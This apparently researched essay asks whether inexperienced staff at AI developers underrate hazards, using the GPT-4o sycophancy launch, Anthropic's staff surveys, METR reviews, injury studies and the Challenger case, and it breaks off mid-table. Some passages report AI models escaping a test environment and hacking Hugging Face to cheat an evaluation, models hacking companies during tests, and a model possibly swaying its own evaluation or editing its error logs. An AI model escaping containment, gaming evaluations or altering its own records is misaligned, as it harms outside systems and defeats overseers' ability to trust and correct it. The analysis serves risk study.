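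OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how a model update led to more flattery. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes that had each seemed beneficial on their own, the new signal weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

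Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to talk to each new model, a step it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI favored the test results over the testers' impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

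OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company had research under way on emotional reliance. But that research had not become part of the release process, so checking for the hazard before a launch was nobody's job. Staff knew about the hazard, and the failure lay in how the company had organised the work.

The people who decided on the launch misjudged the likelihood. They took users' approval as a sign that the model was fine, although users would also approve of a flattering model. Users' ratings had already pushed the model towards flattery in training. OpenAI also underrated the severity. It said afterwards that it had not been focusing on how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

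The testers handled it best, because they reported that something seemed wrong even though they couldn't name it. Willison (2025), a blogger who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers. OpenAI gives nobody's age but describes the testers as experienced, so the case offers little support for blaming inexperienced testers. We can't tell from the account whether more experienced decision-makers would have listened.

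How bad the decision looks depends on how often testers complain, and that figure is missing. If they say that half of all updates feel slightly off, and most of those updates prove harmless, overruling them was a sensible habit that failed once. If they seldom complain, it was a serious error. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. Under that rule, someone in Karl's position could hold a launch without first proving what the odd result meant.

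### Risks inside the company

OpenAI saw the GPT-4o problem within a weekend because so many people were using the model. Fewer people see a fault in an internally deployed model. Research staff also have more say over internal use than over a public launch, since they often give an agent its task and its access to other systems. Their appreciation of risk therefore has a more direct effect on internal use.

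Internal models may also have fewer safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a briefing by Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI. Chan said that models inside the companies may not have gone through much safety testing, and that the tests companies publish may not represent how their staff use the models. Two disclosures in July 2026 involved such models. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled its safeguards for the test. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, and Anthropic said they were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

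Testers have a good reason to switch safeguards off, because a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about how well it could attack if someone removed the refusals. Staff who test a model's hacking skills know that it might hack something, but they seem to have misjudged the chance that it would get out of the test environment and hack real systems. Chan suggested that the missing safeguards may have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not name any.

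Staff can also knowingly accept an internal hazard because they are in a hurry. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively, "under time pressure", to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic warned that teams may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand, and that a model with bad aims could then influence its own evaluation. The company did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, and said it was developing mitigations.

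Checks on internal use are recent. In February 2026, Anthropic for the first time reviewed a model's behaviour before deploying it widely inside the company. The model was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic allowed 24 hours for the review. The same month METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, began a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, which it published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

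### Staff opinion as evidence

Anthropic has used its research staff's opinions as evidence in deciding how dangerous a model is. The danger is that models will speed up the building of better models until people can no longer keep up with the checks. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its safety framework set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the automated tests for them to show that it was still well short of this threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

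Eleven of the 16 thought the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher in their field, even after three months of improvements to the software around it. Three thought it likely with such improvements, and two thought it possible already. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card states that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive made the final ruling that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

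The survey was also the main support for a wider risk report, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as fifteen who put it at one in a million. An engineer could not use such an answer to tell whether the risk was below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

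The follow-up could only push the result in one direction. Some of the eleven reassuring respondents may also have misunderstood the threshold, by imagining a harder one, but Anthropic reported no follow-up with them. METR had no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the statement that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold was inaccurate. The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Its title included the ruling it was for, and the table with the most important question was about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

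There was good reason to doubt that staff could judge this at all. When asked how much more productive the model made them, they gave answers ranging from 30% to 700%. METR had also become sceptical of people's estimates of how AI changes their own work after running randomised trials of its effect on programmers. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and a "very unlikely" option, defined as a chance below 1%.

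METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view at the time of the release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he responded to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes", but thought that the release was justified and that every other developer's system was worse.

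In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements. The share of worrying answers barely changed, from 31% to 28%. This time the company did not follow up, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had. It ruled that the model was below the threshold mainly on the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how their work was going.

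These surveys made research staff's judgement a formal part of the decision, so if inexperience led them to misjudge a model, the mistake could affect the outcome. The surveys also show how a company can discount a minority. Anthropic treated five dissenting answers as probable misunderstandings. It may well have been right, but the answers would have looked the same at first if those five people had understood the question and were giving a warning.

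### An outside check on the company's judgement

By August 2026 the framework had a different threshold. In Cotra's summary (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), a model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. That month Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

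METR read the private version of the report, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how it differed from the public one. The private report's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

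The public report thus understated an acceleration that the company had estimated quite carefully in private. The analysts knew about the hazard, quantified it and recorded their doubts. The sentence in the report placed the number below the threshold and left out those doubts. Anyone who relied on it, however experienced, would have underrated the risk.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific meaning. It matters only because the framework has a threshold at 2, which gives a company close to it a reason to choose its words carefully. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the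 threshold. Outsiders have little chance of checking this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

### Who has judged AI progress best

Forecasts of AI capabilities are another check, because many can be scored within a year or two. They affect how likely a person thinks a harm is. Someone who expects models to be poor at hacking in 2027 will also expect few AI-assisted attacks that year.

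Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had predicted. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they had promised within six months mostly happened within six to 18 months.

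Some forecasts badly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

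Forecasters in another survey did much better. Epoch AI found that their median predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly close, including 40% on FrontierMath against an actual 40.7%. They already expected more from 2025 than Todd expected from 2026, so estimates of how well "forecasters" judge AI depend heavily on which forecasters answer. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they guessed 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is perhaps the benchmark in that survey most obviously connected with misuse.

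On this evidence, people at the top of AI companies do not underestimate what their models will be able to do. They have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, and progress has happened to be rapid. Their record does not show whether they foresee harm, which depends on how people use the models as well as on what the models can do. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, although they underestimated the technology itself.

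People also tend to be too confident in their estimates. Carlini, a computer scientist, asked people questions about future AI and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. Although they could answer "between 0 and 100", many gave such narrow ranges that on one question at most half of them could be right. Todd's groups differ in occupation and Carlini's respondents were largely his own readers, so neither exercise can show whether younger or less experienced people are more prone to such errors.

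## Whether inexperience makes people underrate hazards

Forecasts of AI progress say little about whether experience improves a person's judgement of danger. Studies of factory workers, engineering students and rocket engineers say more, because they compare newcomers with veterans or follow the same people over time. Whether they support the critics of AI developers depends on what the critics mean by inexperience, which could be any of four things:

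- Youth, meaning few years of life.
- Short tenure.
- No practice in running hazardous systems, such as reactors, airliners or hospital wards.
- Little knowledge of people unlike oneself, including how they live and what they might do with an AI model.

A 45-year-old nuclear engineer on her first day at an AI developer is inexperienced only in tenure. A 27-year-old who has worked there for five years, and whose friends all write software, has long tenure but may lack the other three kinds of experience.

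### Youth

Futurism called Rob Reich's comparison of AI researchers to teenagers apt, partly because teenagers are often thrill-seekers. Reich's "frontal cortex" remark is mostly wrong if taken literally as a claim about the brains of people aged 25 to 35.

*A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. They took tests of executive function, the abilities people use to hold back an impulse, keep information in mind and plan ahead. In the Stroop test, for example, a person might see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink. Scores improved quickly between the ages of 10 and 15, then more slowly, and reached adult levels between 18 and 20. Very few of the 23 measures changed significantly after that, so a typical 25-year-old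 does about as well on tests like these as a 35-year-old.

*Topological turning points across the human lifespan* (Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues, 2025) used scans of about 3,800 people to map how the connections between brain regions are organised from birth to the age of 90. The direction of change shifted at around 9, 32, 66 and 83, so a 28-year-old is still in a phase that began in childhood. That does not mean the brain is unfinished at 28 in any way that affects judgement. One measure, how efficiently the network connects distant regions, peaked at 29 and then declined, so using it to gauge judgement would favour 29-year-old researchers over 57-year-old executives.

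There could still be small differences among young adults that most research misses. *Temporal Course of Interference Control from Early to Late Young Adulthood* points out that most studies of cognitive development group everyone from 18 to 30 together as adults. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the rate of change at every tenth of a year, and they still found little change after 20.

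People with adult self-control may still choose to take more risks when they are young. *Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe* (Mata, Josef and Hertwig, 2016) compared survey answers from 147,118 people in 77 countries. In the vast majority of countries, people's stated willingness to take risks declined with age. A researcher of 25 is therefore probably somewhat more willing to take risks than one of 55. But being willing to take a risk does not mean underrating it, since a climber can know the odds of a fall precisely and go up anyway. Most of the risk in deploying a model also falls on other people, and someone who accepts risks to themselves is not necessarily careless about risks to others.

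*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than 30 years of studies of unethical choices in organisations, such as lying and cheating, and compared characteristics of the person, the moral issue and the organisation. Age had only a weak relationship with unethical choices. The organisation's ethical climate and culture mattered more. Having a code of conduct made no detectable difference, but enforcing it did. If safety frameworks work the same way, a developer's staff will pay more attention to the framework after seeing executives delay a launch because of it, whatever their average age.

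Most of the studies in the meta-analysis were correlational, and some of the link between climate and misconduct may reflect reverse causation, because people who cheat have a reason to say that everyone around them does. Misconduct is also an imperfect proxy for misjudging hazards, since an honest researcher can still misjudge them. The meta-analysis is most useful as evidence against one version of the critics' claim, that young staff are less responsible people. If they were, three decades of research should have shown a clearer effect of age.

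### The first months in a job

The evidence on short tenure is much stronger, and most of it concerns injuries. Young workers have more accidents than older ones, perhaps because they are immature or because more of them are new to their jobs. Curtis Breslin and Peter Smith, of the Institute for Work & Health in Canada, tried to separate the two explanations. They used Ontario's workers' compensation claims for 2000 that involved time off work, together with a labour survey, to calculate the rate of claims per amount of work. They adjusted the rates for age, sex, industry and type of occupation.

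*"Newness" and the risk of occupational injury* (Institute for Work & Health, 2009) reports that people in their first month in a job made four times as many injury claims as people who had been there for more than a year. In the second month, the rate was just over half that of the first. After adjustment for tenure, teenagers and young adults still had higher claim rates than others, but the effect of age was much smaller, because much of the apparent risk of being young came from being new to the job.

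Breslin and Smith found higher claim rates among new workers in every age group, and the link between newness and injury was stronger among older adults. A later study led by Breslin found that the extra risk to new workers persisted over ten years while claims overall became rarer.

Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013), in *Job tenure and work injuries*, examined whether having done similar work elsewhere helps newcomers. They followed 58,271 men in manual jobs in Italy and allowed for the time each had previously spent in the same industry. Among men aged 30 or younger, those in their first six months had a 41% higher risk of injury than those who had been in the job for over two years. For men over 40, the difference was 22%. Both studies found that being new raised the risk at every age, but the effect was larger for younger workers in Italy and for older workers in Ontario. The Italian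 effect looks much smaller partly because it is an average over six months, while the risk in Ontario was highest in the first few weeks.

Experience in the industry gave some protection. Men who had spent more than five years in it had about 7.0 injuries per 100 years of work, compared with almost 10 for men who had worked before but had spent less than a year in that industry. This second group includes people with long careers in other fields. Men who had never worked before had only 7.1, so the injury rate did not simply fall with each year of experience. One possible reason is that employers give complete beginners easier tasks or watch them more closely. An AI developer may be tempted to assume that an experienced recruit from another field needs no guidance.

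The injury research has weaknesses. A systematic review by Breslin, Dollack and colleagues, *Are new workers at elevated risk for work injury?* (2019), found a higher risk for new workers in four of six studies of acute injuries, such as cuts and falls. Six other studies, of strains and similar disorders, gave insufficient or limited evidence. This pattern makes sense if newcomers mainly lack knowledge of local hazards. A worker who doesn't know that a machine jams can lose a finger on the first day, but repetitive strain takes time to develop, however well they know the machine.

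Experienced colleagues can pass on this local knowledge. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a review of research on young workers, describes Canadian apprentices who often sidestepped safety rules to meet production demands. They were less likely to do so when experienced co-workers showed them how to balance safety with productivity. New workers may not get this knowledge from formal training, because employers often don't provide it. In a Canadian survey described by the Institute for Work & Health, over three quarters of employees in their first year said they had received no safety training.

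Fast growth makes this kind of guidance scarce. The institute also reports that Ontario firms that grew by more than 25% in a year had claim rates about 8% higher than firms of stable size, and that newly opened firms had rates 25% higher than others. In the year Anthropic more than tripled in size, each original employee would have had at least two and a half newcomers to guide.

The fourfold figure does not transfer to AI research, for two reasons. A sawmill worker who misjudges a blade usually finds out at once, which is presumably one reason injuries fall so steeply after the first month. A researcher who misjudges a model may harm strangers months later and never hear about it, so the equivalent of that first month could last for years. Injury rates also do not measure what people believe. A new worker may fear the saw and still not know that its guard sticks. The injury studies are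 mainly evidence about whether newcomers know that a hazard exists, and show much less about whether they misjudge its likelihood or severity.

### What engineering students learn to care about

One line of research suggests that technical training can make people less careful rather than more. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010) followed 245 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College and Olin College. In their first and third years, the students rated from 1 to 5 how important various things were to a successful career. In their first and fourth years, they rated from 1 to 4 how much they personally cared about improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need. Cech averaged these four ratings into a measure of "social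 consciousness".

| What students rated | First year | Third or fourth year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities (out of 5) | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology (out of 5) | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines (out of 5) | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Social consciousness (out of 4) | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

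On average, these students still considered professional and ethical responsibilities important. The value they placed on understanding how people use machines fell the most. This change is the most relevant to AI deployment, where much of the harm depends on what users do.

Cech blamed the degree programmes. Students who thought in their first year that their programme valued ethics, policy and a broad education tended to lose less of their concern. But this perception, together with the students' sex and college, accounted for only about 4% to 6% of the variation in how much students changed on the two combined scales. Cech calls the relationship causal, which is too strong, because the study measured a programme's emphasis by the student's own impression of it. Students who already care about ethics may be more likely to notice when a teacher mentions it.

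A larger study in 2014 had similar results. Cech's slides for *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* describe a sample of 326 students, 55% of them at MIT. According to The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, their concern did not recover after they started work. The main limitation is that Cech did not survey students of other subjects. IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues* notes that the decline could therefore be common to all students. Cech accepted that it might reflect a general growth in cynicism among young adults, but thought engineering programmes should worry if they did nothing to counteract it.

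If the decline in the students' concern is real, it weakens the critics' case against young AI staff. Over four years of education, the students became better engineers but apparently less interested in the people who would use their work. A doctorate in machine learning, followed by several years at a frontier developer, could reduce that interest further, though nobody appears to have measured this.

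Some teaching does seem to help. Cech and Cynthia Finelli, an engineering professor, surveyed over 500 working engineers in the United States for *Learning to prioritize the public good*. Engineers who remembered formal training in their duties to the public were 30% more likely than others to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have acted on one. Training in engineering classes had more effect than training at work or through professional societies, and nearly a third of the engineers had never received any. Those who remember an ethics lesson may have been likely to notice problems without it, so these percentages probably overstate the effect of training.

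In a related study, researchers interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering about AI. Most were deeply concerned about its effects on the public, but the majority felt unprepared to deal with these problems at work. Some said their courses treated ethics as a "soft skill". These students are more like the people AI developers hire than Ontario's sawmill workers are. Their answers suggest that new graduates may well recognize a hazard and care about it without having learned how to respond.

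People who know few people unlike themselves find some hazards hard to imagine. Suppose one person in 300 has a condition that makes a flattering chatbot dangerous to them. A researcher with 150 acquaintances would have a 61% chance of knowing nobody with the condition, even if those acquaintances were a random sample of the population. If they are mostly healthy young engineers, the chance is higher. Yet a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in April 2025, would reach about 1.7 million people with the condition if its users were typical of the population. Interviews with users or complaints from the public would help this researcher much more than growing older among the same colleagues.

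### Learning about rare failures

The critics assume that people learn to respect danger by being around it. The injury figures suggest that this is often true of common dangers, but experience can be falsely reassuring about rare ones.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked people to choose between losing 3 units for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the participants who were told the odds, 64% chose the certain loss. Others had to learn the odds by pressing buttons to see sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, and only 28% of them chose the certain loss. They typically pressed about 15 times. If seven of those presses went to the risky option, there was a 48% chance (0.9⁷) that they never saw the large loss, and so had little reason to accept a certain loss to avoid it.

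The same arithmetic applies to model launches. Suppose each launch has a 1% chance of a serious failure, independent of the others. The chance that *n* launches all go well is 0.99ⁿ. For 20 launches it is about 82%, so about four out of five people with that much experience would never have seen a serious failure. A person would need to watch 299 launches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which would take about 25 years at one launch a month.

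If 1% of launches fail and each person has watched 20, most people will have seen no failures and might put the risk near zero. About 17% will have seen exactly one, a rate of 5%, and may think launches are five times as dangerous as they are. Nobody's record can show the true rate, because the lowest rate above zero in 20 launches is 5%. A majority vote would therefore tend to underrate the hazard, even though the average of everyone's records would be about right.

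Twenty successful launches do not show that launches are safe. At the usual 95% level, that record is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as about 14%. It is dangerous because 20 successes feel like strong evidence to the people who watched them. A newcomer who has watched none lacks that confidence and may have to ask what the risk is.

Pooling records solves much of this problem. If 15 people have each watched 20 different launches, they have seen 300 in total, and there is a 95% chance that at least one of them has seen a failure. Mature industries pool experience on a large scale. Very few reactor operators have lived through a meltdown, but operators generally practise for one in simulators and study reports of accidents at other plants. The nuclear engineer in the earlier example would bring what she learned from this training to an AI developer, and it would be more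 useful than her own years of running a reactor without incident.

AI models keep changing, so a person's past launches are an even poorer guide to the next one than this arithmetic suggests. People can learn from near misses, which are more common than disasters and do little harm, if they treat them as warnings.

### Normalisation of deviance

Groups often stop treating near misses as warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed all seven crew members. A group sees something unexpected, decides after some analysis that it is acceptable, and treats it as ordinary once nothing bad has followed.

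Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would not damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one. The engineers found that a ring could survive more erosion than this, noted that a second ring sat behind it, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the analysis and accepted a wider range of damage. By January 1986, the shuttle had returned safely 24 times.

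That record of 24 safe flights was much weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the whole programme. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 70%.

Vaughan's explanation suggests that experienced people can underrate hazards too. The engineers were not novices, they mostly followed NASA's procedures for assessing risk, and each decision seemed reasonable given the one before. They had seen the damaged rings one at a time, between flights that came back with no damage, whereas investigators could look at all of them together after the accident.

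Staff at an AI developer might gradually come to accept a hazard if, for example, an agent sometimes edits the log of its own errors during tests. The first time this happens, the team delays the launch for two weeks and traces the edits to a harmless formatting routine. The next model does it more often, and the team cites the earlier investigation. By the fourth model, the behaviour is on a list of known issues, and nobody checks whether the formatting routine is still the cause. A new employee who reads the log may be the only person who finds the edits strange, but if she reads the list first, she may learn that they are normal. Anthropic has warned of a similar drift, in which teams working under time pressure may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

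Vaughan studied a single case that ended in disaster. Engineers on any complicated project accept many small anomalies, and most never hurt anyone. A list of known issues proves little, because a company that stopped for every anomaly would never launch anything. Better evidence is whether the team wrote down in advance how much anomalous behaviour would be too much, and whether it has since moved that limit.

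### The certainty trough

Another objection to relying on seniority is that people one step removed from technical work can be more certain about it than the people who do it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this pattern among people who built, bought and criticised guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The people who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy had doubts about them. They knew, for instance, that the missiles were tested over the Pacific but would fly over the Arctic in a war. People one step away, who used the figures and were committed to the missile programme, were the most certain. Outsiders who distrusted the programme, or who favoured a rival technology such as bombers, were also very uncertain. MacKenzie called the pattern the certainty trough, because the middle group sits in a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance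 from the work.

At a frontier developer, the research staff who build and run a test are the closest to it. They may know that half the questions were ambiguous and that the model might have scored higher with another week of work. An executive may receive only a one-line report that the model is below the threshold. Something similar happened to Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had accelerated its research, for which the private report included substantial doubts that the public report omitted. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, moving decisions from young researchers to older executives could give them to the most confident people at the company.

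MacKenzie's curve may not hold everywhere. He drew it as a rough sketch and did not measure anyone's certainty on a scale. Myanna Lahsen, in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), found that climate modelers knew their models' flaws in detail, but some had invested so much of their careers in the models that they were reluctant to dwell on those flaws. Atmospheric scientists who worked mainly with observations could be more critical. AI researchers could be similarly reluctant, especially if they own shares in the company.

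### How much of this applies to AI developers

The evidence that inexperience makes people underrate hazards is strongest for short tenure. At AI developers, short tenure should matter mainly because new staff don't know local facts, such as which monitoring tool misses things, which test gave a false pass last year and who needs to hear about an odd result. Senior recruits lack this knowledge too, and a company can provide it quickly by pairing new staff with established colleagues and keeping a readable record of past failures. There is reasonable but less direct evidence that a narrow technical education leaves people less interested in how others use what they build. Among people over 20, there is little evidence that youth causes misjudgement, although younger people are somewhat more willing to take risks.

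Experience with hazardous systems is the hardest kind to assess. It helps when people have learned about others' accidents and made a habit of investigating small ones, but years of uneventful launches can make their judgement worse. An AI developer seeking this experience should therefore ask candidates from aviation or nuclear power which failures they have studied, as well as how long they worked in the field.

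All of this is inferred from other kinds of work. A frontier developer could test directly whether its less experienced researchers underrate hazards by giving all its research staff the same mock test report, with a worrying result in an appendix, and recording who mentions it. Comparing the answers by age, tenure and previous career would take a few days, and the company already has the necessary personnel records.

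## What surveys show about AI researchers' attitudes to risk

No frontier developer appears to have published a comparison of that kind. The closest substitutes are surveys of AI researchers, most of them at universities, about the dangers of their field. The surveys measure researchers' opinions of these dangers but not how they would respond to them.

Surveys can partly check the critics' argument. If inexperience leads researchers to underrate danger, newcomers to the field should on average report less concern than people who have worked in it for decades.

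### Estimates of catastrophe

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the group's October 2023 survey of researchers who had published in any of six leading AI research outlets in 2022. The group offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses replied (15%).

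Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

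The numbers are less precise than they look. Grace and colleagues also asked random groups of respondents different questions about extinction. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, while another gave 10% for the chance of this happening through a failure to control AI. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. An answer of 5% probably reflects general unease rather than a calculation. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers at two of the same conferences a similar question about outcomes, and their 524 respondents gave the worst outcome a median probability of 2%.

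Old survey figures are still in circulation. In September, Fortune (2026) reported the 5% and 10% medians from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Only 162 people had answered that survey's question about control, months before ChatGPT launched. The 2023 answers are also dated. Those respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but OpenAI's system solved one in 2026.

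The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked about the problem that an advanced AI may do exactly what someone asks for instead of what they want. More than half of respondents called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Many researchers may therefore take a hazard seriously without treating it as their own concern.

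### The one thing that worries them

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers without asking them for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently published papers and obtained 4,260 usable responses, 4.3% of those invited. Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but about 5.3% of those invited finished it.

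These researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public. Among the researchers, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public in an official survey, and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. The difference may partly arise because people who think a technology does more harm than good seldom choose to work on it, though a critic could call it complacency.

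The team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the category for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, accounted for 3.4%.

The 3% figure for existential risk in the paper's abstract depends on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4.0% of answers, and smaller ones covered advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of answers, since some answers fell into more than one category. Such concerns are still in the minority, but they are more common than the 3% suggests.

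The common answers are more relevant to the critics' complaint about deployment than the rare ones. Nearly a quarter of respondents mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a model is deployed, so these researchers knew that deployment can go wrong. Many of them saw users as the problem, though, and O'Donovan and colleagues found some signs of a division of labour in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. But two thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects.

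### The dispute over framing

The UCL team thinks AI Impacts was wrong to ask for probabilities in its survey, because this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves out other ways of thinking about harm. The team also points out that AI Impacts concentrates on existential risk.

Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers are not expert forecasters and that large effects of question wording are evidence against the accuracy of the answers. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples.

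The UCL question has a different weakness, because each person could name only one worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and is certain that it will fill the next election with fake videos, could answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to UCL. If every researcher thought this way, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that nobody was most worried about existential risk, so the two results are compatible. The team's article for a wider audience, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not", but a question about the single greatest worry can't support that claim.

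Grace and colleagues asked respondents to rate separately how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, which is consistent with the UCL results. But every scenario received one of those ratings from more than 30% of respondents, including one in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful.

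Other objections concern who took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Mitchell had ignored an invitation to take part, and guessed that more junior people, who have less email to answer, were more likely to reply. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, some questions have few answers because the organisers sent most questions to only a random fraction of respondents, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

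Mitchell's guess about junior people was at least partly right, because researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. How much this skews the results depends on how much senior researchers' views differ from those of junior researchers.

### Career stage

Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing how many people in each group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more:

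| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
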